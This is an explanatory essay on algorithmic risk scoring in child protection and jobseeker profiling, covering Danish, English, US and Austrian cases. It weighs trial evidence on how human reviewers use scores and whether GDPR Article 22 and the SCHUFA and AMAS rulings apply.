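The earliest attempt was in Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, which wanted to find children at risk before anyone sent a notification. From 2017 it planned to combine data from different welfare departments and give families points for risk factors, including divorce. AlgorithmWatch's *Denmark* lists 3,000 points for a parent's mental health problems, 1,000 for a missed medical appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment.

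If the model picked out a child, a specialist adviser would make a preliminary assessment, and the municipality might then offer the family help. Fast Lappalainen's *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence* says that the municipality would take no further action if the family declined. The project's managers argued that this process protected privacy because only the computer would go through everyone's data, and staff would see only the families it selected.

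Gladsaxe needed an exemption from privacy rules to merge the data without consent, but its request was refused. Ratner and Schrøder report that the Ministry of Interior refused because it liked the idea and preferred to change the law for all municipalities. AlgorithmWatch reports that the data protection authorities refused. In March 2018 the Danish government cited the model in its plan to combat what it called ghettos. Newspapers attacked the model as mass surveillance of families, and several parties withdrew their support. Gladsaxe never put the model into use.

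### The Danish Decision Support tool and its audit

Meanwhile, a group of Danish researchers was building Decision Support, a tool closer to Allegheny's. It would produce a score only after someone had sent a notification, using only data social workers could already look up. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring piloted it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, audited the version used in the pilot. They obtained the model's structure and coefficients through a freedom of information request, but not its training data. The developers declined to share the code or the results of their own evaluation. Since the model was a simple formula with nine inputs, the auditors could still calculate scores for fictional children.

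Hansen and colleagues criticised how the developers had tested the model. The developers had standardised the variables, using the average and spread of each one, before they set aside 30% of the data for testing. Information about the test cases therefore leaked into the training, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. Hansen and colleagues could not measure the effect, but it was probably small, because averages over some 120,000 notifications would hardly change with the choice of test cases. The more serious problem is that nobody outside the team could check the tool's accuracy.

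The proxies for maltreatment were weaker than Allegheny's. The developers classed a child as maltreated if, within six months of a notification, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe notification or began a preventive measure. These measures range from foster care to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club, and the documents did not show which of them counted. Poorer municipalities use more of these measures, while families who can buy such help privately do not appear in the data. Severe notifications were also both an input and an outcome, so the score partly predicted further reports about families that people had already reported.

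The scores were inconsistent, mostly because of the weight the formula gives to age. Each year of a child's age adds about 0.011 to the raw score, and one ordinary recent notification adds about 0.044, as much as four years of age. The tool converts the raw score to a scale from 1 to 10. A 17-year-old who has never been the subject of a notification gets an 8, while a newborn whose parents have been reported for substance abuse gets a 6.

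The 17-year-old in this comparison is hypothetical, since staff would use the tool only after a notification. But the same pattern appeared in the pilot. The tool gave a 10 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, and the social worker raised their own risk rating from 4 to 8. It gave a 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect, but the social worker in that case kept their rating of 9.

Hansen and colleagues call this age discrimination and found no research suggesting that teenagers are in so much greater danger. They attribute the difference mainly to the authorities receiving more notifications about older children. A toddler cannot tell a teacher what happens at home, so a lack of notifications is weak evidence that a toddler is safe.

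### What the developers changed, and where the project stopped

The developers describe a newer model in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* (Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, 2024). It predicts a single outcome, placement outside the home, and gives a child who was later placed a higher score than one who was not about 86% of the time. The developers now rank children only against others of the same age, so a two-year-old and a 17-year-old each get a 10 if they are in the riskiest tenth for their age.

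This removes the difference in scores between age groups, but it assumes that every age group is equally at risk, and nobody knows whether that is true either. The developers also left out ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. In their analysis, children from better-off families were much less likely to be placed outside the home than other children with the same score. They point out that such families may have relatives and other support that make it safer for the child to stay. If the difference instead came from bias in past decisions, leaving socioeconomic status out of the inputs does not remove that bias from the outcome the model predicts.

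Hansen and colleagues also objected that nobody told the families in the pilot about the algorithm or let them opt out. The developers say that social workers used the prototype only on notifications they had already decided. If so, the score could not have affected what happened to those families.

A second pilot would have used live cases. In 2021 a scholar of administrative law argued publicly that the pilot would be unlawful, because officials must consider individually which information they need about each child, while the tool collects the same data every time. The state attorney, who had approved the project, reaffirmed that approval in March 2022, but the team decided against testing on live cases. In 2024 the developers wrote that the legal questions were still under debate and that they had postponed both the pilot and a planned randomised trial.

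The other two Danish projects were more modest. One municipality built a program to find urgent notifications in its email, but showed staff the results only after they had set their own priorities. Another had a program that picked notifications out of an inbox, but ended it in 2022 because it cost money and made no difference. Ratner and Schrøder conclude that none of the four projects was fully implemented.

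### Pilots in England and a withdrawal in Sweden

English councils turned to predictive systems after deep cuts to their funding. Redden listed Thurrock, Newham, Tower Hamlets, Hackney and Bristol as trialling or using them in child welfare. Bristol was developing its own system, while Hackney worked with a private company, Xantura.

Hackney's tool, like Gladsaxe's, was used to identify, before they came into contact with social workers, families who might need help. According to Fast Lappalainen, it combined data including school attendance, rent arrears, housing repairs, antisocial behaviour and domestic violence. The records stayed pseudonymous until a family passed a risk threshold, when the system alerted the professionals responsible. Nobody told the families or offered them a way to opt out, and the council refused researchers' requests for information, citing Xantura's commercial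 interests.

According to media reports, the tool found seven children in need of support whom the council had not known about. Hackney ended the pilot in 2019 after concluding that it would not deliver the expected benefits, mainly because the data and the predictions were not good enough. The following year What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research body, reported finding no evidence that machine learning identifies children at risk well.

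The Swedish municipality of Norrtälje bought a tool that compared the text of a new report with earlier ones and proposed a preliminary assessment. After a legal review, the municipality decided not to deploy the tool, because Swedish law restricts searches of past reports that did not lead to an investigation.

These projects ended or stalled over permission to merge data, the legality of collecting it, poor accuracy, cost and bad publicity. None of those obstacles depends on whether a human makes the final decision.

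### Would Article 22 apply?

The teacher's call can serve as a test, if one imagines that a European municipality used Allegheny's tool and its rules.

A child-protection investigation very probably counts as a similarly significant effect, even if the investigator finds nothing wrong. It is much closer to an unannounced home visit, which the Dutch data protection authority considered significant, than to an ordinary tax check. Officials may question the children and inspect the home, and the parents know that their children could be removed.

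Gladsaxe's offer of voluntary help is a weaker case for a significant effect, since the family could refuse it. But on the Dutch authority's reasoning, the effect would become significant if the municipality stored or shared the risk label. With Decision Support, a score might change only how urgently the social worker treats the case, because Danish law requires an assessment of every notification. That could still matter a great deal for a child in immediate danger.

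Screening out a report is also a decision, like leaving a tax return unchecked, and it concerns the child as much as the parents. For a child in danger, it can do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect children from serious maltreatment, as Fast Lappalainen explains. In *Z and Others v United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found against the United Kingdom because social services had left four children in severe neglect despite repeated reports over four and a half years.

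However, most children whose cases are screened out are not in danger, and the decision may have no effect on them. If Article 22 requires an actual effect, no one can know on the day of the call whether it applies. The Dutch authority believes it is enough that such decisions can significantly affect a child. On that reading, every decision to screen out a case meets the condition.

The social worker's part is harder to classify. If the score falls in the middle range and the screener weighs it against the teacher's account, the decision is AI-assisted and Article 22 does not apply. With a score of 18, the decision is AI-assisted if the supervisor reads the report and agrees that someone should visit the family, but solely automated if the supervisor lets the default stand without reading anything. Written reasons might not show which of these happened, because the rules require a justification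 only for an override.

The Dutch authority would also expect the official to know what produced the flag. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises interviews in which screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Even a screener who read the teacher's report carefully might not meet this stricter test.

Villumsen and colleagues argue that nobody could base a decision solely on their score, because it leaves out the content of the current notification. That is a good reason not to rely on the score alone, but a social worker with a full inbox and a 24-hour deadline might still do so, handling notifications in order of score from 10 to 1.

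In Gladsaxe's design, an adviser would have looked at every family the software selected, so the decision to contact a family would probably have been AI-assisted. The only solely automated decision would have been not to look at the other families. Most families would want that outcome, but it could leave a child at risk unnoticed.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself can also count as a solely automated decision if the supervisor "draws strongly" on it. With the first version of Allegheny's tool, supervisors overrode the default to investigate in about a quarter of high-risk cases. Following the default in the other three quarters arguably amounts to drawing strongly on the score, but it falls short of the "in almost all cases" described in the judgment. The argument is weaker still for scores in the middle range.

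It is also unsettled whether that judgment covers an authority that both calculates the score and makes the decision. In Hackney's arrangement, the private company's position looks more like SCHUFA's, but a company that scores families on a council's instructions is normally only a processor, which handles data on behalf of the controller. The council, as controller, would then be responsible for both the score and the decision.

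If Article 22 did apply, the municipality would need a statute, like the council in the housing-benefit example. Asking for consent would let a parent suspected of abuse block the assessment. For the tool to use health data, such as a parent's psychiatric history, the statute would have to serve a substantial public interest. Under Recital 71, a solely automated decision of this kind should not concern a child. The Article 29 Working Party did not read this as an absolute ban and accepted that such decisions may sometimes be necessary to protect a child's welfare.

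### What the family would learn

The table shows the rights the boy's mother would have under the GDPR if the case had happened in Europe. National law can limit any of these rights, for example to protect an investigation or the person who made the report.

| | If Article 22 does not apply | If Article 22 applies |
|---|---|---|
| That the authority profiles families | Yes, under the general duty of transparency | Yes, with notice of the automated decision |
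| The score and the data behind it | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
| How the data produced the score | Not clearly | Yes |
| A fresh look by a person, and a chance to reply | Only under other law | Yes, or equivalent safeguards in the statute |

Even if Article 22 did not apply, she could find out that her daughter scored 18 and see the records behind the score. If the data warehouse had confused her with someone who had been in jail, she could have the error corrected. But she might not learn that the jail record, rather than the alcohol or the missed school days, had raised the score from 14 to 18. If Article 22 applied, she should be able to learn this under the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

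Either way, the information would probably come late, and the investigator may already have visited. The investigator is the only official she meets but could not explain the score to her, because Allegheny's rules keep investigators from seeing it so that it doesn't influence the investigation.

An authority can choose to tell families more than the law requires. Villumsen and colleagues intend their score to be visible in meetings between social workers and families, along with its inputs and the factors that raised or lowered it. In Hackney, by contrast, families did not know about the tool, so they had no reason to ask for anything.

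If the municipality screens the report out, the children may need a review, and Article 22 helps least in that case. The rights would belong to the children, but parents normally exercise them for a two-year-old and a nine-year-old, and this report is about the mother's drinking. The teacher cannot invoke Article 22 either, because the decision is not about the teacher, but can call again.

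## Trials of what the human adds to the score

Article 22 treats a decision as less dangerous once a person has really considered it. In the example of the teacher's call, the mother has fewer rights if a supervisor reads the report before anyone visits. That makes sense only if the supervisor contributes something, such as by catching a misleading score or using facts the software didn't have. Researchers have tested whether staff do this in American child-protection offices, in some cases by randomly choosing which families' scores the staff could see.

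### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports. A team heard the allegation, looked up the family's history and discussed whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one in about 30% of cases.

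The researchers' system randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when the household first appeared. For one group, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that, like Allegheny's, predicted a child's removal from home within two years; for the other, the screen showed no score. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could look up themselves, and did not use the new allegation. The score never triggered a default decision. Consulting the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

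To find out whether children were safer, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which, unlike removals, do not depend on what child-protection staff later decided. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, and combined them into an index of harm.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in just under 5% of such trials. Injury admissions were 21% lower with the score, at about 13.2 per 100 children compared with about 16.6 without it. The equivalent probability for that difference is 6.8%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

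Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the six declines meets that standard on its own. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Using the score without following it

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate a child with a high score. The investigation rate barely varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it.

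Having the score changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams screened out with the score also had somewhat less harm in their later hospital records than those screened out without it.

Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history, so the team could give more attention to everything else. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new, according to notes of their discussions. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. A team discussing the teacher's call might take a score of 18 as a summary of the family's long file and spend its time on whether the mother's drinking had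 recently got worse.

When a team tried to open a score and the system was down, the children fared about the same as those in the group without scores. A prompt to look therefore seems not to have been enough to change the children's outcomes, though Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about family history.

These results show that a score can improve human decisions. The trial is less conclusive about whether a human improves on the score, which matters more for Article 22. The law did not allow a third group in which software decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They assumed that the software would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, and they made other assumptions in its favour. For example, they assumed that a child whom workers had investigated, but the software would not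 have selected, would have been no worse off without the investigation.

Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams using the score did better than a simulation of the software deciding alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human contribution is clearer in who is investigated. The software alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

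The results on race need more caution. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children at similar risk, while teams with the score investigated both groups at comparable rates. But only 170 of the children, about 4%, were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had only a couple of dozen children. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others also shrank by half or more with the score, but not by a statistically significant amount.

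### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the trial randomised whether they received a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

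In both counties a person made the decision, and whether that person had seen the score affected families. In Northampton, unlike in Colorado, the decisions moved in the direction of the score, and some children went into foster care who would probably have stayed at home if the supervisor had not seen it.

The fall in later reports suggests that many of those decisions were right. However, a later report is weaker evidence than a hospital visit. A child in foster care is no longer at home for a neighbour to worry about, so more placements could reduce reports by themselves. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports in Colorado and consider such reports a noisy measure of children's welfare.

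A local news report, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, described how the county used its tool during a trial run. A first worker read each report without seeing the score. If that worker decided against an investigation, the decision needed a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor ran the file through the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file, and the county dropped the matter. The procedure may have differed in the randomised trial.

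One worker had considered the family, so the decision not to investigate was not solely automated. But a low score effectively determined that nobody would check that worker's judgment. If the worker had misjudged the danger, the child lost a second chance of protection because of the score.

### When the score was wrong

Neither trial directly shows whether people notice a bad score, but a technical fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test this. After the county introduced its tool in 2016, the fault made some scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of real figures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, builds on their 2020 conference paper and compares the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

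After screeners began using the tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they followed a score less often when it was wrong. They could see many of the same records as the model and had also heard the allegation, so they had some chance of spotting a family whose score looked too low. But most of the errors were mild, so they do not show how staff would respond to a wildly wrong score.

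Automation bias can lead a person to miss a danger because the software did not flag it, or to act on a flag despite evidence against it. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners avoided the first error when the score was too low. They found a slight tendency towards the second when a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Requiring approval made it harder to ignore a high score, apparently even when the score was wrong.

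The same default may have had a benefit. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared Allegheny's decisions before and after the tool arrived. Before, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, for which the default was usually to investigate.

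If this is right, the tool reduced disparities most where the rules gave staff the least discretion. But Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after the tool was introduced. They did find that staff using the tool produced much smaller disparities than the tool would have produced alone. The two analyses used different methods and versions of the scores, and their disagreement is unresolved. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose study was more favourable to the tool, disclosed in a 2024 draft that two of the three of them had built it under contract to the county.

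### Scores that change little

The score had less influence in other offices. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports but did not change how many high-risk reports they investigated. The effect faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often.

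This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the two sessions received somewhat different kinds of report. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as comparing the two sessions before and after the tool arrived, but concede that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. It is therefore hard to know how much of the difference existed before the tool arrived.

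They also examined whether the colour shown with the score affected decisions, and found no consistent pattern. Reports just inside the red "very high" category were more likely to be investigated than nearly identical reports just inside the orange one. But at another boundary the higher category led to fewer investigations, and the other two boundaries made no difference, so the result for the red category may be due to chance.

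Recordings of meetings help explain why a score might change so little. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The team could see a score for a random subset of the reports, and had instructions to form a first view before looking at it. Workers found middling scores useless, and one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

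When a score contradicted a team's view, the team usually explained the score away, often by saying that the model gave too much weight to old history or did not account for the present report. The second objection was often correct, since the model did not use the new allegation. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its own view, so a wrong score that confirmed a wrong judgment would have gone unchallenged.

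Only two decisions changed because of a score, one a 16 and the other a 20, and both times the team became more willing to act. This is probably because a worker who ignores a 20 risks more blame if the child is later hurt than a worker who makes an unnecessary visit.

The table compares the five studies of screening decisions that looked at what staff did with correctly calculated scores.

| Study | Who could see the score | What changed in decisions | Later outcomes |
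|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five, with no default | Which children they investigated, but not how many | Less harm in hospital records |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | More placements and services for the highest-risk children | Fewer later reports |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners and supervisors, with a default for high scores | Smaller gap between Black and white children | Smaller gap in removals |
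| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning teams | Fewer low-risk investigations, with a fading effect | Conflicting results on later reports |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Teams, after a first discussion | Very little | Not measured |

Some offices use scores later, once an investigation is under way. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared more than a million investigations in 121 counties before and after counties adopted such tools. Investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among poor children and those at high risk. Later confirmations did not fall, although the tools are meant to prevent repeated abuse. With the most widely used of these tools, a high score triggers an extra review by a supervisor, so more human attention did not mean less intervention for the families who received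 it.

### Experiments with less reassuring results

The Colorado teams had the advantages of working in groups, information the model lacked, and time to talk. Many people who use algorithmic advice have none of these advantages, and laboratory and online experiments often show less benefit from their input.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023. They tested for automation bias by comparing how readily people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no greater deference to the algorithm. In the second experiment, however, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, a pattern called selective adherence. If an official overrides the software mainly when it favours an unpopular group, human discretion adds discrimination to the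 decisions.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the officials were unusually alert to discrimination because a recent national scandal over childcare benefits had exposed the harm a biased risk model could do. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for the same officials ten years later.

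Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested the effects of having a human in the loop in an online experiment with 292 people, published in 2024. Participants chose between a prediction from an algorithm and an equally accurate one from another person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its prediction. But they were less likely to intervene when predictions were least accurate, and being able to intervene made the final decisions less accurate.

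Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above fairness.

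Language models may make a reviewer's job harder, because they supply fluent reasons along with a recommendation. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose fictional patients with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The researchers gave half of them advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. Training alone evidently did not make the doctors reliable at catching plausible mistakes. The trial was small, and the doctors could not examine a real patient.

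These experiments do not refute the Colorado result, because online participants have little at stake and usually know nothing that the software does not, so they have little to add. But many real reviewers are in the same position. A bank employee who sees a credit score and a one-page form is more like Sele and Chugunova's participants than like a team of social workers with a family's file.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

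In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 such policies and drew on the evidence then available about how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot protect against errors, bias or inflexibility as these policies require.

Green builds on this point to argue that human oversight gives a flawed system legitimacy without making it safer. If a policy promises that a human will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, and the public worries less about it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the employee who failed to intervene.

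The main reply to Green is that newer evidence makes the first claim look too sweeping, at least for trained staff with information of their own. Colorado's social workers made better decisions with a score and did not defer to it, and Allegheny's screeners often did not follow wrong scores. A second reply is that removing the human may be worse. In both Grimon and Mills' simulation and Fogliato and colleagues' analysis, the software alone would have produced larger disparities than people using it.

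Neither reply fully answers the second claim. The trials show that oversight can work under certain conditions, but a law such as Article 22 lets an organisation avoid its restrictions without testing for those conditions or showing that its reviewers catch mistakes. The experiments suggest that conscientious people often miss them.

Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it plans. The public could then review that case and reject it. The Colorado trial is close to the evidence he asks for, but it was expensive and slow, and few councils or employers could run one. A smaller test would still be better than none. For instance, they could put some deliberately wrong scores into practice cases and count how many the staff catch.

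Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that if staff gradually stop responding to a score, an agency could make investigation the default for high-risk reports and require reasons for an override, as Allegheny has done. This might make better use of an accurate tool, which may achieve little if staff can easily ignore it. In Europe, it would also bring the agency closer to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, because requiring staff to justify ignoring the score leaves less for them to add.

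### Good judgment under a strong influence

The evidence also exposes a problem with the SCHUFA test, which depends on how closely outcomes follow a score. In Colorado, the score changed which families were investigated, even though children with high and low scores faced investigation at similar rates. A lawyer with access to every file might therefore have concluded that the score did not matter. Only the random assignment revealed its influence, and only across thousands of children. Nobody can say which particular families would have avoided an investigation without the score.

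Northampton's supervisors are easier to fit into the legal categories, because the score led them to intervene more for the children with the highest scores. But each of those decisions may still have been AI-assisted in the full sense, with a competent person reading the records and agreeing that the child was in danger. The score can be the reason a child was removed from home even when the supervisor's judgment was good.

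The combination's better average results matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to adopt such a tool, and preventing about three injury admissions for every 100 reported children would be a strong reason to do so. But a family has an interest in knowing about the score because of what may have happened in its own case. If the mother in the teacher's call has someone else's jail record in her file, the county's average results do not correct the mistake, and she is the person most likely to notice it.

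The trials cannot show that keeping scores secret from families contributed to the benefits, because they varied whether staff saw a score, not whether families were told about it. Explaining scores to thousands of families would take staff away from children in danger, and there may be good reasons to delay telling a family until an investigation is over. One could also argue that the screener has already given a family's case a fair hearing.

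The Associated Press reports that families and their lawyers in Allegheny are not allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the tool played in a decision. Even with a careful screener, the mother might be unable to point out that the jail record belongs to someone else.

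## Jobseeker profiling in Austria: a court tests the caseworker's role

The American trials could measure what staff did with a score, but European courts usually have less evidence when they decide whether a person or a machine made a decision. In Austria, the public employment service and the data protection authority spent five years in dispute over a system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. Caseworkers would have had the final say, and the courts had to decide whether that kept the system outside Article 22.

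### How the system sorted jobseekers

Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice, began developing AMAS (the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, or labour market opportunities assistance system) in 2016. It tested the system from November 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for caseworkers from January 1, 2021. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, listed ten inputs: age group, gender, citizenship (by group of countries), education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupational group, employment history, the regional labour market, and how long the person had been registered with the service. AMAS did not take account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

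AMAS used these data to calculate the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period, and put the person in one of three groups based on the result. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) takes the cut-offs from official documents. A trade news report, PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, describes the support in more detail.

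| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than 66% for at least three months' work in the next seven months | Quick placement, with little training |
| Middle | Everyone else | The full range of measures, and most of the money |
| Low | Less than 25% for at least six months' work in the next two years | 90% to 95% of measures, but no expensive specialist training |

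The service wanted to spend the most on the middle group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the other two groups' chances of being hired. Allhutter and colleagues add that the service planned to hand the low group over to an outside organisation.

In an illustrative model in the documentation, being a woman lowered a person's score by 0.14, and care responsibilities counted only for women. The service defended this as the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The deduction could move a woman from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more support, or from the middle group to the low one, where she would get less.

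Suppose AMAS gives a 52-year-old bookkeeper a 22% chance of six months' work within two years, which puts her in the low group. In the interview, she tells her caseworker that she has just finished a payroll course. AMAS does not account for the course, because it records education only as compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship or a school-leaving diploma. The caseworker can move her to the middle group. If they disagree about her prospects, the caseworker must record the disagreement in her support agreement. But the caseworker cannot change the 25% cut-off or what the service offers each group.

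### The ban and the first appeal

The Austrian data protection authority sent the employment service a list of questions in March 2020 and received answers on August 11, according to the labour minister's written reply to parliament, Kocher (2021). Five days later, the authority banned AMAS starting January 1, 2021, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority's main objection was that the law gave the service general tasks but did not expressly allow it to profile people. It argued that profiling creates new information about a person, an "informational added value", which the law has to mention.

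It also thought AMAS broke Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but argued that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could review whether it followed them. It could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the profile alone.

The service appealed, and on December 18, 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. Under the guidelines, caseworkers had to discuss the result with the jobseeker before deciding, and the service had trained them not to adopt it unquestioningly, so the court found that the decisions were not solely automated.

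The authority had warned that shorter interviews would lead caseworkers to routinely adopt the computed result. The court replied that the case was not about whether the service followed the rules in practice. This answer was weak because the Article 29 Working Party's test depends on whether staff really influence the result, so a court cannot decide whether Article 22 applies without asking what they do, or are likely to do.

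### The Supreme Administrative Court applies SCHUFA

The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on December 21, 2023.

The employment service won on the authority's main objection. The court held that the service does not exercise official power when it advises jobseekers or draws up a support plan, so the stricter Austrian rules for public authorities did not apply. Under the GDPR, a law need only describe the public task clearly enough, without naming each use of data that serves it. Getting people into work was also a substantial public interest, which justified using data about their health.

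The court annulled the 2020 ruling on Article 22. It held that AMAS's calculation is itself an automated decision if it largely determines which group a jobseeker is placed in and that grouping has a legal or similarly significant effect. The caseworker's final say does not prevent this, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. Caseworkers' training and instructions might show that the grouping did not depend solely on AMAS, but they did not rule out that AMAS was decisive.

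The Federal Administrative Court had not established which other factors caseworkers would consider, or how much each would count. The Supreme Administrative Court therefore could not decide whether AMAS was an automated decision, and it sent the case back for an oral hearing.

The employment service both calculates and uses the score, whereas in the SCHUFA case an agency calculated the score and a lender used it. The court still applied the SCHUFA judgment, warning that a separation between the calculation and the decision it shapes, which may be purely formal, does not take the calculation outside Article 22. This is only one national court's view, but it suggests that organisations cannot avoid the SCHUFA ruling by building their own scoring models.

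The Austrian ruling also bears on how strongly a score must influence a decision. The German text of the SCHUFA judgment uses one word, *maßgeblich* (roughly "decisive"), where the English uses two phrases, "draws strongly" and "a determining role". German was the language of the case, so it is harder to argue that drawing strongly on a score is a lower standard than giving it a determining role.

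If Article 22 applied, the employment service would need a law authorising the automated decision and protecting the people affected. The court found no such provision in the service's own statute but left open whether another legal basis existed. AMAS could therefore have been unlawful because caseworkers relied on it too heavily, even if all its ordinary data processing had a sound legal basis.

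The service might also have argued that the effect on jobseekers was too small to count as significant. Nobody in Austria is entitled to a particular support plan or course, and the court found that the purpose of advising jobseekers is not to decide their claims to unemployment benefit. The low group would also have kept access to most measures. But if a specialist course was the bookkeeper's best route back to work, she might reasonably regard losing the chance to take it as a significant effect.

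### The controls behind the 2025 ruling

On September 1, 2025, in case W256 2235360-1, the Federal Administrative Court again annulled the ban. According to PPC Land, the court distinguished AMAS from the SCHUFA case because caseworkers had real authority to decide. Their involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", and they were authorised, or even obliged, to depart from the computed result if their own assessment differed.

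The court relied on a series of controls. Most of them show what the service told or enabled its caseworkers to do, and only a few could show what the caseworkers did.

| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Training to assess prospects independently and to consider what AMAS leaves out | What the service tells caseworkers |
| Authority, or even a duty, to correct the result | What the service tells caseworkers |
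| A personal interview before every assessment | That caseworkers meet the jobseeker, if they keep to the rule, but not that the meeting affects the result |
| A computer-generated explanation of each classification | What caseworkers can consult |
| A representative in each regional office who checks doubtful results | What caseworkers can ask for, or what they do if the office counts their requests |
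| Written records of disagreements with jobseekers | What caseworkers do, but only when a jobseeker objects |
| Software that cannot overwrite a caseworker's correction | That corrections last, not that caseworkers make any |
| An ombudsman in each office | How the service handles complaints, from people who know enough to complain |
| Monitoring of how often caseworkers change the result | What caseworkers do in all cases |

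The interview and the training matter more than this table might suggest. Caseworkers learn things about motivation, debts and qualifications that AMAS lacks, and in the American trials the staff who used scores well were those with information of their own. The explanation of each classification also partly meets the Dutch data protection authority's demand that officials know what produced a flag. This is a much better design for human oversight than one in which a clerk only clicks "confirm".

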